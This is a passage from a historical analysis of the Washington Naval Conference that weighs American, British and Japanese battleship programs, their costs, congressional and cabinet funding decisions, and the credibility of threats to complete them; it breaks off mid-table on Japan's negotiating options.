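The three nearly finished battleships were also the smallest of the fifteen ships. They displaced 32,600 tons each, compared with 43,200 for a South Dakota and 43,500 for a battlecruiser (the last figure is from the naval reference site Navypedia). The fifteen totaled exactly the 618,000 tons that Hughes offered to scrap. Only the three battleships were more than 60 percent complete, and they made up 16 percent of that tonnage. Weighted by tonnage, the whole program was about a third complete.

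### What it would have cost to finish

Contemporary estimates of the remaining cost differed. Thomas Buckley's 1970 history, *The United States and the Washington Conference*, collects several. Maurer refers readers to Buckley without choosing among the estimates, and notes that even the pace of the work can only be estimated, because it depended on how much money the Navy had.

If the Navy had spent its money in step with construction, the $330 million Hughes cited would have bought about a third of the program, and the remaining two-thirds would have cost about $660 million. That estimate is probably too high, because the Navy had already paid for many parts that were not yet in the ships. After the treaty it reused some of these parts, using some of the South Dakotas' guns for coastal defense and putting their armor and boilers into older battleships.

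As the earlier worked example showed, a threat to finish ships depends on what the builder still has to pay, not on what it has already spent. Hughes had good reason to mention the $330 million already spent, since it showed how much the United States was giving up. But for the British and Japanese, the remaining bill was a better guide to whether the ships would be finished.

The treaty's immediate effect on American spending may have been small. In March 1922, according to a cable in the Taranaki Daily News (1922), a House subcommittee expected naval reductions to save at least $175 million in the next fiscal year but traced only $9 million directly to the conference. Taken at face value, the figures mean Congress was cutting the Navy heavily for other reasons. However, the subcommittee had reason to claim credit for the savings, and the cost of ending shipbuilding contracts may have offset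 much of what the treaty saved in its first year.

### What another year would have changed

Maurer estimates that another year of work would have brought each ship 20 or 25 percentage points closer to completion. Five of the six South Dakotas and two of the battlecruisers would then have been more than half built, and the Colorado, Washington and West Virginia might have been finished within eighteen months. He doubts that governments would still have had the political will to scrap ships that far along, and thinks the conference met while the loss was still tolerable.

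His rate is close to that of the South Dakota, which reached 38.5 percent completion in about 23 months, or 20 percentage points a year. But the Washington had advanced by 29 points a year and the battlecruiser United States by only 9, so a single rate probably puts the Washington's completion too late and overstates the battlecruiser's progress. Early work on a ship may also go more slowly than later work, so the battlecruiser's past pace is an uncertain guide to its future pace.

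British officials had expected the battlecruisers much sooner than that pace implied. In February 1921 the Admiralty forecast that all six, except perhaps the Ranger, would be ready around the end of 1924, though it warned that it could not make an accurate forecast (Hansard, 1921). To meet that date, the battlecruiser United States would have had to advance by about 30 percentage points a year after February 1922, more than three times her average until then. At Maurer's rate, she would have been finished between the summer of 1925 and the summer of 1926.

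A delay of a few months would therefore have affected each group of ships differently. The three most advanced battleships were already close to the point where the United States would gain little by stopping work on them. The South Dakotas were approaching the stage where a threat to finish them would be more believable but an offer to scrap them would be harder to make. The battlecruisers, which Harding particularly wanted, still needed several years of appropriations, and a single hostile Congress could have left most of them unfinished on the slipways.

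## Whether Congress would have paid to finish the ships

Congress authorizes a warship, which allows the Navy to order it, and separately appropriates the money, usually one year at a time. The 1916 act authorized all sixteen capital ships but provided only about $139 million for the first year's construction of ships of every type. Later Congresses had to appropriate the rest. The threat to finish the program therefore depended on legislators who reconsidered it every year and who, after 1918, no longer had a German fleet to worry about.

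A Congress that had lost interest in battleships could refuse to authorize more, cut funding to slow work on the ones under construction, or cancel them. Refusing to authorize more would have capped the American fleet at the strength it would reach when the 1916 program was complete, but that fleet would still have outclassed Britain's and Japan's. Slowing work would have kept the remaining cost of each ship high and given Britain and Japan more time to respond, but only cancellation would have removed the threat to them.

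Between the armistice and the Washington Conference, Congress refused new capital ships and allowed work on those already authorized to fall behind, but it canceled none of them. It never authorized the second program that Wilson requested in 1918. The Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on policy, reminded Congress in 1919 and 1920 that the 1916 program was behind schedule.

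### Borah's resolution of December 1920

Wilson had argued that the United States must either join the League of Nations or arm itself for a world of rival powers. Senator Borah had helped keep the country out of the League and, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, wanted to show that staying out did not require a bigger navy. On 14 December 1920 he introduced a resolution urging the president to call a conference with Britain and Japan on naval reductions. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that he doubted whether either country was willing to reduce its navy.

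Navy Secretary Daniels was meanwhile asking the House naval committee for about $600 million. Two days after Borah introduced his resolution, the Harvard Crimson editorial *Practical Disarmament* (1920) reported that Daniels considered a five-year check on construction a "blunder worse than a crime." It predicted that Congress would probably side with Borah unless Daniels could explain why the country needed such preparations in peacetime. According to Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament*, Daniels was urging Harding by the end of the month to call an international conference himself, but American building continued.

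The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an amended version of the resolution on 20 January 1921. The amended version proposed a prompt treaty to reduce the three naval programs over five years, according to a cable in the Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921). The resolution then stalled in the full Senate. A report in Utah Digital Newspapers describes how Reed Smoot, a Utah Republican, prevented a vote, while Thomas Walsh, a Montana Democrat, wanted to send delegates to the League's disarmament commission instead. Borah answered that general disarmament was impossible for now but a naval agreement could achieve real results.

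Borah's resolution asked for reductions by all three countries and would not by itself have stopped work on any ship. Senators who wanted the battleships finished could support a conference as long as construction continued in the meantime. But a separate resolution from Borah that January raised the possibility of suspending the program for six months to investigate the Navy's needs. The General Board replied in February that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet, and construction continued.

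### The fight over the naval bill

In February 1921 the House came close to a direct vote on whether to continue the program. Representative Brooks of Illinois proposed withholding money for the 1916 ships until the incoming president called a disarmament conference. Papers Past's *Naval Armaments* reports that the House rejected his amendment and passed a naval bill with funds to continue building. The Senate did not finish the bill before that Congress expired on 4 March, so the House passed a new one in late April. The Congressional Record (1921) shows that the Senate received it on 29 April.

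Harding did not yet want Congress to tell him to hold a conference. On 4 May the Senate Naval Committee, following his wishes, rejected Borah's proposal to authorize one, according to *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021), a post on the history blog JFK+50. Borah and William King, a Utah Democrat, then held up the appropriation bill. *Obstruction in Senate*, a cable of 16 May in the New Zealand Herald, reported that the Senate had not voted on any of the bill's provisions. Borah complained that the American navy needed 20,000 more men than the British navy, which had a worldwide empire to protect.

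On 24 May, supporters of a large navy won a Senate test vote, 45 to 23, on whether to keep 120,000 sailors, but a senator could want more sailors without wanting more battleships. The Senate bill now came to nearly $500 million, according to a New York Tribune report cited in JFK+50's blog post *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021). By the end of the month, the Senate had also unanimously adopted Borah's conference proposal as an amendment to the bill.

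Harding gave way too. He wrote to Frank Mondell, the Republican leader in the House, that he cared much more about a favorable attitude in Congress than about the wording. The House then adopted Borah's amendment by 330 votes to 4, the Auckland Star reported. On 6 July the Senate accepted the final version of the naval bill by 43 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*. The margin overstates the enthusiasm for battleships, because senators who wanted naval cuts were also voting for the conference, but few senators voted against a bill that would keep the yards working.

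Harding signed the bill on 12 July. U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service for the fiscal year* (1921) provided $90 million for the "increase of the Navy," its term for shipbuilding, but limited the money to vessels already under construction. The yards had laid down the last of the capital ships in June, so all fifteen unfinished ones were eligible. Another section authorized and requested the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on reducing naval spending and building programs over the next five years. Unlike the amendment that the House had rejected in February, this section did not make the money depend on the conference.

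### What $90 million could build

The $90 million consisted of $53 million for hulls and machinery, $33 million for armor and guns, and $4 million for submarines. It was well below the first-year sum in the 1916 act, even though prices had risen sharply since then and most of the cost of the big ships had yet to be paid.

On the upper estimate given earlier, finishing the remaining two-thirds of the capital-ship program would have cost $660 million, or about $10 million for each percentage point of progress across the fifteen ships. The $86 million left after the submarines would then have advanced the ships by about 9 points in a year, and at a steady $86 million a year the yards would have needed nearly eight years to finish them. If the true cost was half as large, the ships would have advanced by about 17 points in a year and taken nearly four years to finish. Maurer assumed 20 to 25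 points when he estimated what another year of work would have achieved.

The Navy may have had unspent money from earlier years, which would have made the work go faster, but the same appropriation also had to cover its unfinished cruisers and destroyers. Unless the Navy had large reserves, the 1921 act paid only for slow progress. It could have sped up work on a few ships only by taking money from the others, and the three nearly finished battleships were the obvious ones to speed up.

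Congress could have stopped the remaining ships by not providing more money, without voting to cancel them. The 1921 act covered the year to 30 June 1922, so if the conference had broken down that winter, the program would have gone back to Congress within months, with congressional elections due in November. The delays of 1921 showed that a few determined senators could hold up a naval bill, though the majority was still willing to pass one.

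### What Harding meant to do if the talks failed

Harding had supported completing the program as a candidate and as president-elect. He argued that a trading nation needed a navy to protect its commercial rights, a need that remained after Germany's defeat. The General Board also insisted that any agreement let the United States finish the 1916 ships.

Harding's remark from October 1921 is more revealing because he made it in private. About a month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that the Americans would begin by talking "sweetly and patiently" to the other powers. If the other powers would not agree, he would tell them that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." The historian Roger Dingman printed the remark in his 1976 book on the origins of naval limitation, and Goldstein and Maurer quote it from that book.

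On 12 October Harding discussed the conference over dinner with Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Lodge wrote in his diary that the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built." Harding also thought the United States had to open with a general offer of limitation that would satisfy the country and put the question directly to the other powers. Lodge was sure that neither Britain nor Japan would accept. He expected their refusal to make the American position clear and put the responsibility for failure on them.

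The third account is the diary of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the former president's son and Assistant Secretary of the Navy. His entry for 20 October records Harding's instructions at a meeting with Hughes and Navy Secretary Edwin Denby. According to the entry, the opening proposal was meant to prove to the country that the administration sincerely wanted limits. If a European power then refused, Congress would support the administration's plans.

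Roosevelt's diary is the strongest of the three accounts because it records instructions to the officials preparing the offer. Harding could have been boasting to the journalist, and he had reason to tell Lodge, whose support he needed in the Senate, that he was serious about the navy. But in all three accounts he intended to build if the talks failed, and together they are good evidence of that intention. They are weaker evidence that he could have carried it out, because he would not have needed a foreign refusal to get Congress behind him if he had been sure of the votes.

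### An offer addressed to Congress

Dingman concluded that the United States shaped its proposal primarily for domestic political reasons. Harding faced a public that wanted lower spending and a Congress that had just asked almost unanimously for a conference. If his proposal were vague, critics could charge that he had never meant to disarm. He could meet the demand for limits by offering to scrap specific American ships, whatever the other governments answered.

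Maurer agrees with Dingman and explains how the same offer could also have helped Harding build the ships. If Britain or Japan turned it down, Borah's supporters could no longer argue that other countries would reduce their navies if the United States only asked. Harding could then have gone back to Congress with a better case for finishing the ships than he had in the spring. Maurer compares this with Ronald Reagan's 1981 proposal to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which was also meant to win domestic support for continuing a buildup if the talks failed.

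This changes the bargaining problem described earlier, because a rival's answer could affect the chance that the ships would be finished. The rival in the worked example would lose 20 if the program were finished and 8 under the limit. Suppose it puts the chance of completion at 30 percent if there is no conference, but at 50 percent if it publicly rejects a fair offer. Without a conference, its expected loss from the ships is 6, so it has no reason to seek a limit under which it would lose 8. Once the offer is public, refusing it raises the expected loss to 10, so the rival does better to accept.

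That advantage depended on Americans blaming the other side. They would have done so readily after an outright rejection in November. A breakdown in January over the ratio or a single Japanese battleship would have been harder to explain to voters, and Borah could have blamed Harding for missing the chance. The administration also had to make an offer that looked generous at home, which meant giving up ships Harding wanted. Harding told Lodge how strongly he wanted the six battlecruisers, and a month later he let Hughes offer to give up all of them.

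### The case that Congress would have stopped paying

There is a good argument that Congress and the public would never have let the Navy finish the 1916 program. Funding for the ships had lagged since the war, and many had yet to reach their most expensive stages of construction. Postwar doubts about battleships also gave legislators who wanted to cut spending a military reason to stop. Through the 1920s, Congress declined to build the Navy up to the strength the naval treaties allowed.

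Congress's actions after 1922 are weak evidence of what it would have done without a treaty. By then Britain and Japan had given up their own programs, so the United States had much less reason to build against them. If the conference had failed, Congress would have decided whether to fund the ships while both countries were free to continue building.

Congress's attitude to Pacific bases is better evidence. Hughes accepted limits on fortifications in Guam and the Philippines because he believed that Congress would not pay for major bases there in peacetime, and The National Interest considers him right. This is evidence against the idea that the country would spend whatever a naval race required. But the bases would have been largely new projects, and Congress had shown that it treated new commitments differently from work in progress, so it could have refused to develop Guam and still paid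 to finish a battleship that was three-quarters built.

Judging by the votes of 1921, Congress would probably have finished the Colorado, Washington and West Virginia, and it might have funded the rest for another year if Britain or Japan had plainly refused a deal. Completing all fifteen ships would have required several more appropriations, probably larger than the last one, and public anger at a foreign refusal might not have lasted that long. The American threat to finish a few battleships was therefore much more credible than the threat to finish the whole fleet that British and Japanese planners feared.

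### What foreign governments could have known

British and Japanese officials could follow the votes in Congress almost as they happened. News that the House had passed the February bill reached New Zealand by cable on the evening of 15 February. The headline, preserved in Papers Past, was that the British navy would be eclipsed. Reports of Borah's obstruction followed in May, and reports of the 330 to 4 vote came in early July. A careful reader could see that Congress was still paying for the ships but would welcome an agreement to stop.

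The debates also affected politics in London. Hansard (1921) records that on 30 May Joseph Kenworthy, a member of Parliament and former naval officer, asked Lloyd George about the Senate's unanimous vote for Borah's amendment. Kenworthy wanted Britain to stop spending on new warships until the outcome was clear. Lloyd George replied that he had followed the Senate proceedings but had not yet received an invitation. The vote could weaken the American position by suggesting that Congress wanted a way out, but it also gave opponents of new British ships an argument for delay.

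Foreign governments had less evidence of how Harding would respond to a refusal. His remark about a race was off the record, and Lodge and Roosevelt were writing in private diaries. Britain and Japan had to judge his determination from his public calls for a big navy, the money Congress had voted and the ships still under construction. Unless someone leaked his plans, his private determination could not have added to American leverage that autumn.

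## Britain: postwar finances and the order for four G3 battlecruisers

As British ministers followed the naval votes in Congress, Britain owed the United States a great deal of money. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), a history drawn from Cabinet and Admiralty papers, puts Britain's wartime borrowing abroad at £1,365 million, including £1,027 million from the United States. Britain had lent its allies even more, but Russia, the largest borrower, repudiated its debt after the revolution. Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million before the war to £7,830 million in March 1920. Interest and other charges on the debt took two-fifths of tax revenue.

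The Navy had unlimited credit until March 1919, when the Treasury again required it to work to annual estimates.

| Financial year | Naval estimates |
|---|---|
| Before the war | About £51 million |
| 1919–20 | £171 million requested, later cut to £158 million |
| 1920–21 | £84 million, later raised to £90 million |
| 1921–22 | About £82 million |
| 1922–23 | About £65 million |

The sharp fall in naval budget requests after 1919–20 is weak evidence that Britain was giving up on its navy. About £75 million of that year's request was for leftover wartime costs that would not recur, and another £45 million was for pay increases.

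The rules that Lloyd George's ministers adopted in August 1919 are a better sign of exhaustion. The services were to plan on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The Navy was to start no new ships and limit its spending to £60 million a year, though it never met that limit in this period. The cabinet's Finance Committee worked out these rules with no Navy representative present. Britain therefore stopped building for lack of money more than two years before the Washington treaty, as the mutual exhaustion account would predict.

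### The one-power standard

Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, had set out the difficulty in a paper for Lloyd George that July. He considered war with the United States almost unthinkable and believed Britain could not win one. He still wanted a navy at least as strong as the American one, because a hostile president with a larger fleet might put unbearable pressure on Britain. He proposed inviting the naval powers to agree on cuts.

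In March 1920 Walter Long, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons that the Royal Navy should not be inferior to any other, a policy that became known as the one-power standard. It was a retreat from the prewar two-power standard. It also tied British spending to decisions in Washington, because if Congress paid for the 1916 program, Britain would have to build new ships or abandon the one-power standard.

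Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the Navy, wanted to lay down four capital ships in 1921 and four more in 1922. In November 1920 the Admiralty compared the fleets it expected in 1924–25 with and without those eight ships.

| Type of capital ship | Britain without new ships | Britain with eight new ships | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Jutland design, over 40,000 tons | 1 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
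| At least 30,000 tons, with guns of 14 inches or more | 13 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| At least 25,000 tons, with smaller guns | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The only British ship in the top row was the Hood. The twelve American ships match the six South Dakotas and six battlecruisers of the 1916 program, so the Admiralty assumed that Congress would pay to finish all of them, even though these were the ships Congress was least likely to finish. The three nearly complete battleships were too small for the top row. If Congress had finished only those three, Britain would have had little reason to build eight new ships.

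### What ministers said in private

The Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy, considered the American program on 14 December 1920, the day Borah introduced his resolution in the Senate. Lloyd George told the committee that only Japan and the United States had navies worth worrying about. He said Britain could not fight the United States, partly because Canada's border was indefensible, and that a shipbuilding competition might be ruinous.

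According to The National Interest, he said that a decision to compete would be the government's biggest since 1914, and possibly bigger than the decision to go to war with Germany. He feared that a new race would lead to war, as he thought the race with Germany had, and that the Americans would demand harsh terms for repaying the war debt. Yet he did not want to accept second place, and on another occasion he said he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas.

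His colleagues disagreed about how serious the threat was. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, pointed out that the Americans were having trouble finding crews for their ships. He warned that new British ships would arouse American pride, and he preferred to accept some risk and look for a diplomatic solution. Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, also wanted to avoid a race. Winston Churchill, the war minister, thought Britain had to remain the strongest naval power, but he wanted to measure that strength by its trained men and older ships as well as its post-Jutland ships.

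Beatty said that Britain must either reach an agreement with the United States or build ships. He was prepared to accept nine post-Jutland ships against twelve American ones, because he expected the British ships to be better designed and supported by a larger number of smaller warships. He added that further delay would leave Britain unable to make armor plate. One armaments works near Manchester had already closed, and Vickers had taken an order to supply armor to Japan.

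The committee agreed that the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, should consult Sir Auckland Geddes, the ambassador in Washington, about the prospects for limiting armaments.

In January 1921 Auckland Geddes passed on a newspaper article, thought to reflect Harding's views, which argued that the United States should wait about three years, until its navy had overtaken Britain's, and then negotiate from strength. He also warned that a group around Harding regarded England as crippled. Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office was less worried. Erik Goldstein recounts in Goldstein and Maurer that Tyrrell thought the new American navy would remain a paper fleet unless the Middle West came to support it, and that he expected Harding to face pressure to cut spending too.

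British officials therefore had both a frightening forecast and good reasons to doubt it. The Admiralty had an interest in taking the American program seriously because it needed a strong rival to justify new British ships. In February 1919, when it was not asking for any, it had called the American threat a bluff. Lloyd George's fear of a race that Britain might lose is more convincing, because he wanted to spend less on the Navy and the American program gave his admirals their best argument for spending more. He could doubt that Congress would finish every ship and still think the risk too great to ignore.

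### The inquiry into the battleship

Early in December, Lloyd George postponed the decision by persuading the cabinet to order an inquiry into whether submarines and aircraft had made the capital ship obsolete, as several retired admirals were claiming in the newspapers. He told the Finance Committee that the Wilson administration would probably put off its own program while it waited for the result. He hoped the British delay would slow American construction, but the Americans kept building.

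Bonar Law chaired the inquiry, and Eric Geddes and Beatty sat on it. Geddes repeatedly challenged naval witnesses who said that Britain had mastered the German submarine by 1918. Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond, who ran the naval college at Greenwich, agreed that the capital ship was still the basis of sea power but opposed Beatty's program. He argued that large ships were useless to a country that could not also afford the cruisers and bases to support them. He expected future battleships to cost about £8 million each.

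The members could not agree, and in March 1921 they submitted two sets of conclusions on facing pages. Bonar Law, Geddes and Sir Robert Horne, the trade minister, found no adequate evidence that the capital ship was obsolete but doubted that Britain should order such expensive ships at that time. Beatty, Churchill and Long wanted to start building immediately.

Churchill went further than Beatty. On 26 February he wrote to Arthur Balfour, who would lead the British delegation at Washington, that Britain was in danger of becoming the third naval power. He proposed building four capital ships a year for four or five years. At Richmond's price of £8 million per ship, the 16 to 20 ships would have cost between £128 million and £160 million. Once the yards were working at full pace, the program would have cost about £32 million a year, more than a third of the naval estimates for 1920–21.

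Starting only four ships would have been much cheaper, at about £32 million in total, or £8 million a year if construction took four years. Britain could have paid for them despite its debts if ministers had been willing to cut other spending or raise taxes. A long race would have been harder to afford, because each year's American ships could have required another British order.

### The decision to build and the G3 design

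The cabinet had to decide while the economy was shrinking; according to The National Interest, British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921. Even the conservative press barons Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere, whose newspapers usually supported naval spending, attacked the cost of battleships. Lloyd George offered Rothermere the post of First Lord of the Admiralty. Rothermere refused, so Lloyd George appointed Lord Lee of Fareham and told him to cut naval spending even if he had to tell the admirals to "go to hell."

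Goldstein writes that in March 1921 the cabinet nevertheless "reluctantly accepted the American challenge" and authorized funds to begin four battlecruisers. On 4 July Lee told the prime ministers of the dominions, Britain's self-governing territories overseas, that Britain had to lay down four capital ships within a year because of American and Japanese construction. He also said there was grave doubt whether Britain could afford even a one-power standard unless the whole empire helped to pay.

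The Admiralty called the design G3. Naval constructors had been working on ships of this size since at least July 1920, when the Director of Naval Construction, Sir Eustace Tennyson D'Eyncourt, had a design for a ship of 48,000 tons, 760 feet long and 112 feet wide. Much of the width was for protection against torpedoes. D'Eyncourt favored bulges along the hull, with outer compartments full of air and inner ones full of water, to keep an explosion away from the ship's interior. But none of the Navy's own dockyards could handle a ship wider than 100 feet, so Britain would also have had to pay for larger docks.

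The G3 was about as heavy as the 1920 design. It was to carry nine 16-inch guns and reach about 32 knots, which would have made it much more powerful than the Hood and nearly as fast as the American battlecruisers. The Admiralty placed the orders in late October 1921 and suspended them on 18 November, six days after Hughes made his offer. It canceled the ships in February 1922, after the delegates signed the treaty.

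### The Geddes committee

While the Admiralty was preparing the orders, the government was looking for large spending cuts. In August 1921 it appointed a Committee on National Expenditure under Eric Geddes, who had argued against new battleships throughout the previous winter. The committee's recommendations became known as the "Geddes Axe."

The committee submitted its first report, which covered the armed forces, on 14 December 1921, a month after the conference opened. Two more followed on 28 January and 21 February 1922. The committee recommended cutting about £21 million from the Navy. The government published the first two reports on 10 February, four days after the delegates signed the treaty.

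The Geddes report could not have caused Britain's decision to accept limits, because ministers welcomed Hughes's offer before they had the committee's recommendations. But they had created the committee because they already wanted large savings, so its appointment is good evidence of the pressure on them that summer.

### Whether Britain meant to build the ships

The naval history website Navy General Board, which is unrelated to the US Navy's General Board, treats the G3s only as bargaining chips. It describes a consensus among historians that Britain formalized the orders a few weeks before the conference only to have something to trade, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships.

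The timing fits this view. By late October Britain had accepted Harding's invitation and knew that naval limits would be on the agenda. A government that only wanted to save money could have waited a few weeks to see what the Americans offered. The Treasury was also hostile to capital ships. In 1919 it had questioned whether they would ever again repay their cost, and in November 1920 Chamberlain warned that a race with the United States would end any prospect of naval savings. Horne, who had opposed new capital ships in Bonar Law's inquiry, became chancellor in spring 1921.

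But the cabinet had authorized the money in March, about four months before the State Department asked whether Britain would attend a conference. Harding was still calling for a big navy, and British ministers had no assurance that he would negotiate. Lee's statement in July also shows that the Admiralty expected to build. Goldstein's account therefore explains the program's origin better than the bargaining-counter view does.

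The two views are easier to reconcile if the cabinet decided to start the ships without deciding to finish them. The first year's payments on a large warship were small, and ministers could reconsider each year, just as Congress could. The cabinet had been interested in an agreement since at least December 1920, so in March it could have seen the ships partly as a way to get one. Lloyd George came close to saying this in July, when he told the dominions that Britain was building to be equal to anybody and so avoid being "dictated to diplomatically."

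Chamberlain's warning shows that the Treasury disliked the expense, but not that it had decided to refuse the later payments. Proving that would require a Treasury or cabinet paper from 1921 containing a plan to stop the ships after the first installment. Without one, the safest conclusion is that Britain meant to begin the G3s if the talks failed and might well have dropped or delayed them if Congress stopped paying for the American ships.

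The G3s were weak bargaining chips by the measure used earlier, because Britain still had almost the entire £32 million to pay, and they were also cheap to give up. Navy General Board notes that Hughes's side counted the four ships in the tonnage Britain was sacrificing, although they existed mostly on paper.

The order also counts against the strongest form of the mutual exhaustion account. Ministers who had banned new construction in 1919 reversed themselves in 1921, when the economy was worse and the press was demanding cuts. The main change was that American and Japanese yards had laid down more ships. This is good evidence that foreign building programs, Japanese as well as American, affected British policy.

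### What Britain gave up and what it saved

Britain gave up its claim to have the world's strongest navy when it accepted equal tonnage with the United States. It had already largely given up that claim by adopting the one-power standard, but a cabinet could have reversed that policy when finances improved, whereas the treaty made equality binding.

The alliance with Japan was a more immediate loss. When the cabinet debated it at the end of May 1921, Curzon argued that it restrained Japan and spared Britain the cost of keeping large forces in the Far East. Lee and Churchill wanted to drop it because it damaged relations with the United States. The cabinet decided to renew it for a shorter term and in a form the Americans could accept. Balfour warned the dominions that ending the alliance might turn a faithful friend into a formidable enemy.

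At Washington, Britain accepted the Four-Power Treaty instead of renewing its alliance with Japan. Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, describes this as turning the alliance into a pact that only required its members to consult each other, and argues that none of the main Washington treaties could have emerged without a wider settlement. On that view, ending the alliance was one of the concessions that made the naval limits possible. Britain also had other reasons to end it, because Canada strongly opposed renewal and the alliance no longer obliged Britain to fight the United States.

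Britain still had to defend its Asian territories. In June 1921 the cabinet had agreed to develop a naval base at Singapore but postponed any major spending for two years. A defense subcommittee expected the base to cost £4.9 million over eight years. The base became more important once Britain could no longer rely on the alliance.

Britain's direct saving on capital ships was less than the cost of four G3s, because the treaty allowed it to build two smaller battleships, the Nelson and the Rodney. Even if each cost as much as a G3, Britain avoided paying for two ships, or about £16 million. The larger saving came from the ten-year building holiday. Without it, Beatty would have wanted four more ships in 1922, for about £32 million, and could have asked for another four the year after if the Americans and Japanese had kept building.

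## Japan: the eight-eight program, its cost and the ratio Tokyo accepted

The Japanese ships that helped push the British cabinet to resume building belonged to a plan that predated the American 1916 program. In 1907, two years after Japan destroyed the Russian fleet at Tsushima, its admirals, generals and politicians agreed that the country needed 25 army divisions and 16 capital ships. Graffagna (1984), in *Images in Perspective*, a thesis on Japanese perceptions of the American navy, explains that the ships were to be eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, all less than eight years old.

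The age limit made the plan much more expensive than a single order for sixteen ships. To keep that many ships under eight years old, Japanese yards would have had to complete two a year indefinitely.

The 1907 policy also named the United States as the navy's hypothetical enemy. Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the United States was at first little more than a "budgetary enemy", a rival large enough to justify the ships the navy wanted. By 1918 more officers thought a war likely, because the two countries were at odds over China, Siberia and anti-Japanese agitation in California. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, navy minister from 1915, told the cabinet in 1917 that the United States was the first hypothetical enemy for purposes of naval armament, but in April 1921 he told an American reporter that the program had no imaginary enemy in view.

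### Why the navy asked for 70 percent

Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be at least 50 percent stronger than the fleet waiting for it. The defender therefore needed at least two-thirds of the attacker's strength, and the navy set its requirement at 70 percent. By this reasoning, Japan could win a war at 70 percent, when the American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than its own, but would lose at 60 percent, when the American fleet would be 67 percent stronger.

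In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a confidential American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. From this and other reports the Naval General Staff, which planned Japan's naval operations, concluded that the United States needed a superiority of at least three to two. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the US Navy's assessment was basically the same, and the American delegation therefore asked for a 40 percent advantage over Japan. Because the two navies made similar assessments, a ratio that satisfied one was bound to worry the other.

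The calculation assumed that the American fleet would fight in the western Pacific after a long voyage. The fleet would arrive with more of its strength if it could refuel and repair in the Philippines or Guam, so a change in those bases could matter as much as a change in the ratio.

### What Japan had built

The sixteen ships of the program were at very different stages when the conference opened. The Nagato was already in service, and the other fifteen were all on Hughes's list of ships Japan was to give up.

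| State in November 1921 | Battleships | Battlecruisers |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Nagato | None |
| Complete or nearly complete | Mutsu | None |
| Under construction | Kaga, Tosa | Amagi, Akagi |
| Material assembled, keel not laid | None | Atago, Takao |
| Planned only | Kii, Owari and two unnamed | Four unnamed |

After fourteen years, half of the program was still only a plan, and Japan had none of its eight new battlecruisers. Like the American program, it would be finished only if several more legislatures funded it.

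### Paying for the program

Japanese governments had funded the ships in installments. Okuma Shigenobu's government agreed in the winter of 1915–16 to pay for four capital ships. In 1917 Hara Kei, whose party had just won an election, worked out new taxes to pay for more battlecruisers. Hara became prime minister in autumn 1918, just after riots over the price of rice had spread across the country. His finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, drew up a stopgap budget with no large increase for arms. In exchange, Hara promised the services to fund the whole eight-eight program from fiscal year 1920, and the army agreed to wait until naval spending began to fall. Graffagna emphasizes that Hara's promise did not depend on what happened to the American program.

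Kato already doubted that Japan could keep up. In February 1919 he told a budget subcommittee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that if Japan tried to compete with the United States it was "simply not up to it." The US Navy had by then laid down only one of its sixteen new capital ships, the Maryland, so Kato was judging American wealth more than the ships it had begun building, as Kydd's model of arming would predict. Asada argues that Kato, who had designed the current version of the program, was the first to see that it would remain a paper plan, and that he knew a continued race would mean financial ruin. He still wanted battleships. In December 1919 he told the Diet that the lessons of the war had strengthened the navy's faith in the big ship and the big gun.

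Japan's wartime boom ended in a slump in 1920, but the Diet kept funding armaments. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921), a cable from Tokyo dated 27 March, reported that both houses had passed, without a recorded division, a budget giving half the national revenue to armaments. The houses attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people found it harder to make a living.

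The naval history blog Warshipsresearch's *japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022) summarizes a note from the Dutch embassy in Tokyo that gives figures for that budget and the next one. The navy's share in the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Fiscal year | Navy | Army | Army and navy, share of state budget | Navy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 499 million yen | 273 million yen | 49% | About 32% |
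| 1922–23, preliminary | 394 million yen | 253 million yen | 44% | About 27% |

In November 1921 the government cut the navy's planned 1922–23 budget of 479 million yen by 85 million, or 18 percent. The finance minister said the cut would not affect the eight-eight program. The Dutch naval staff did not believe him, and the navy, which was building seven capital ships, would have struggled to save that much elsewhere. Work in the yards continued while the government waited for news from Washington.

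If mutual exhaustion was enough to stop the building, Japan should have made cuts before a treaty was in prospect, as Britain did in 1919. Instead, the Diet funded the ships in March 1921, when the slump was already evident, and the first cut in these figures came in the month the conference opened. This is good evidence that Japan would have kept building for at least another year if the talks had failed. It is much weaker evidence that Japan would have completed the program, because the eight ships it had not started would have required large payments well into the 1920s.

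Takahashi became prime minister in November 1921, after an assassin killed Hara. He wanted money for education and public works, and The National Interest quotes his view that "we must be frugal where we can be frugal." He later told the Diet that the conference would allow Japan to spend less on the armed forces and have "a little surplus for the future." Because Takahashi was in charge of the budget, a limit on battleships was close to a benefit in itself for him, but the naval staff regarded it as a threat to the country's defense.

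### The options Tokyo considered

To prepare for the talks, the navy's leaders drew up several outcomes they might accept. Maurer lists four, from completing the program to freezing existing fleets. Comparing these with the ships in the earlier table shows that they would have required very different sacrifices.

| Option | Battleships and battlecruisers in the program | What Japan would have given up |
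|---|---|---|
| Eight-eight | 16 | Nothing |
| Eight-six | 14 | Two battlecruisers not yet begun |
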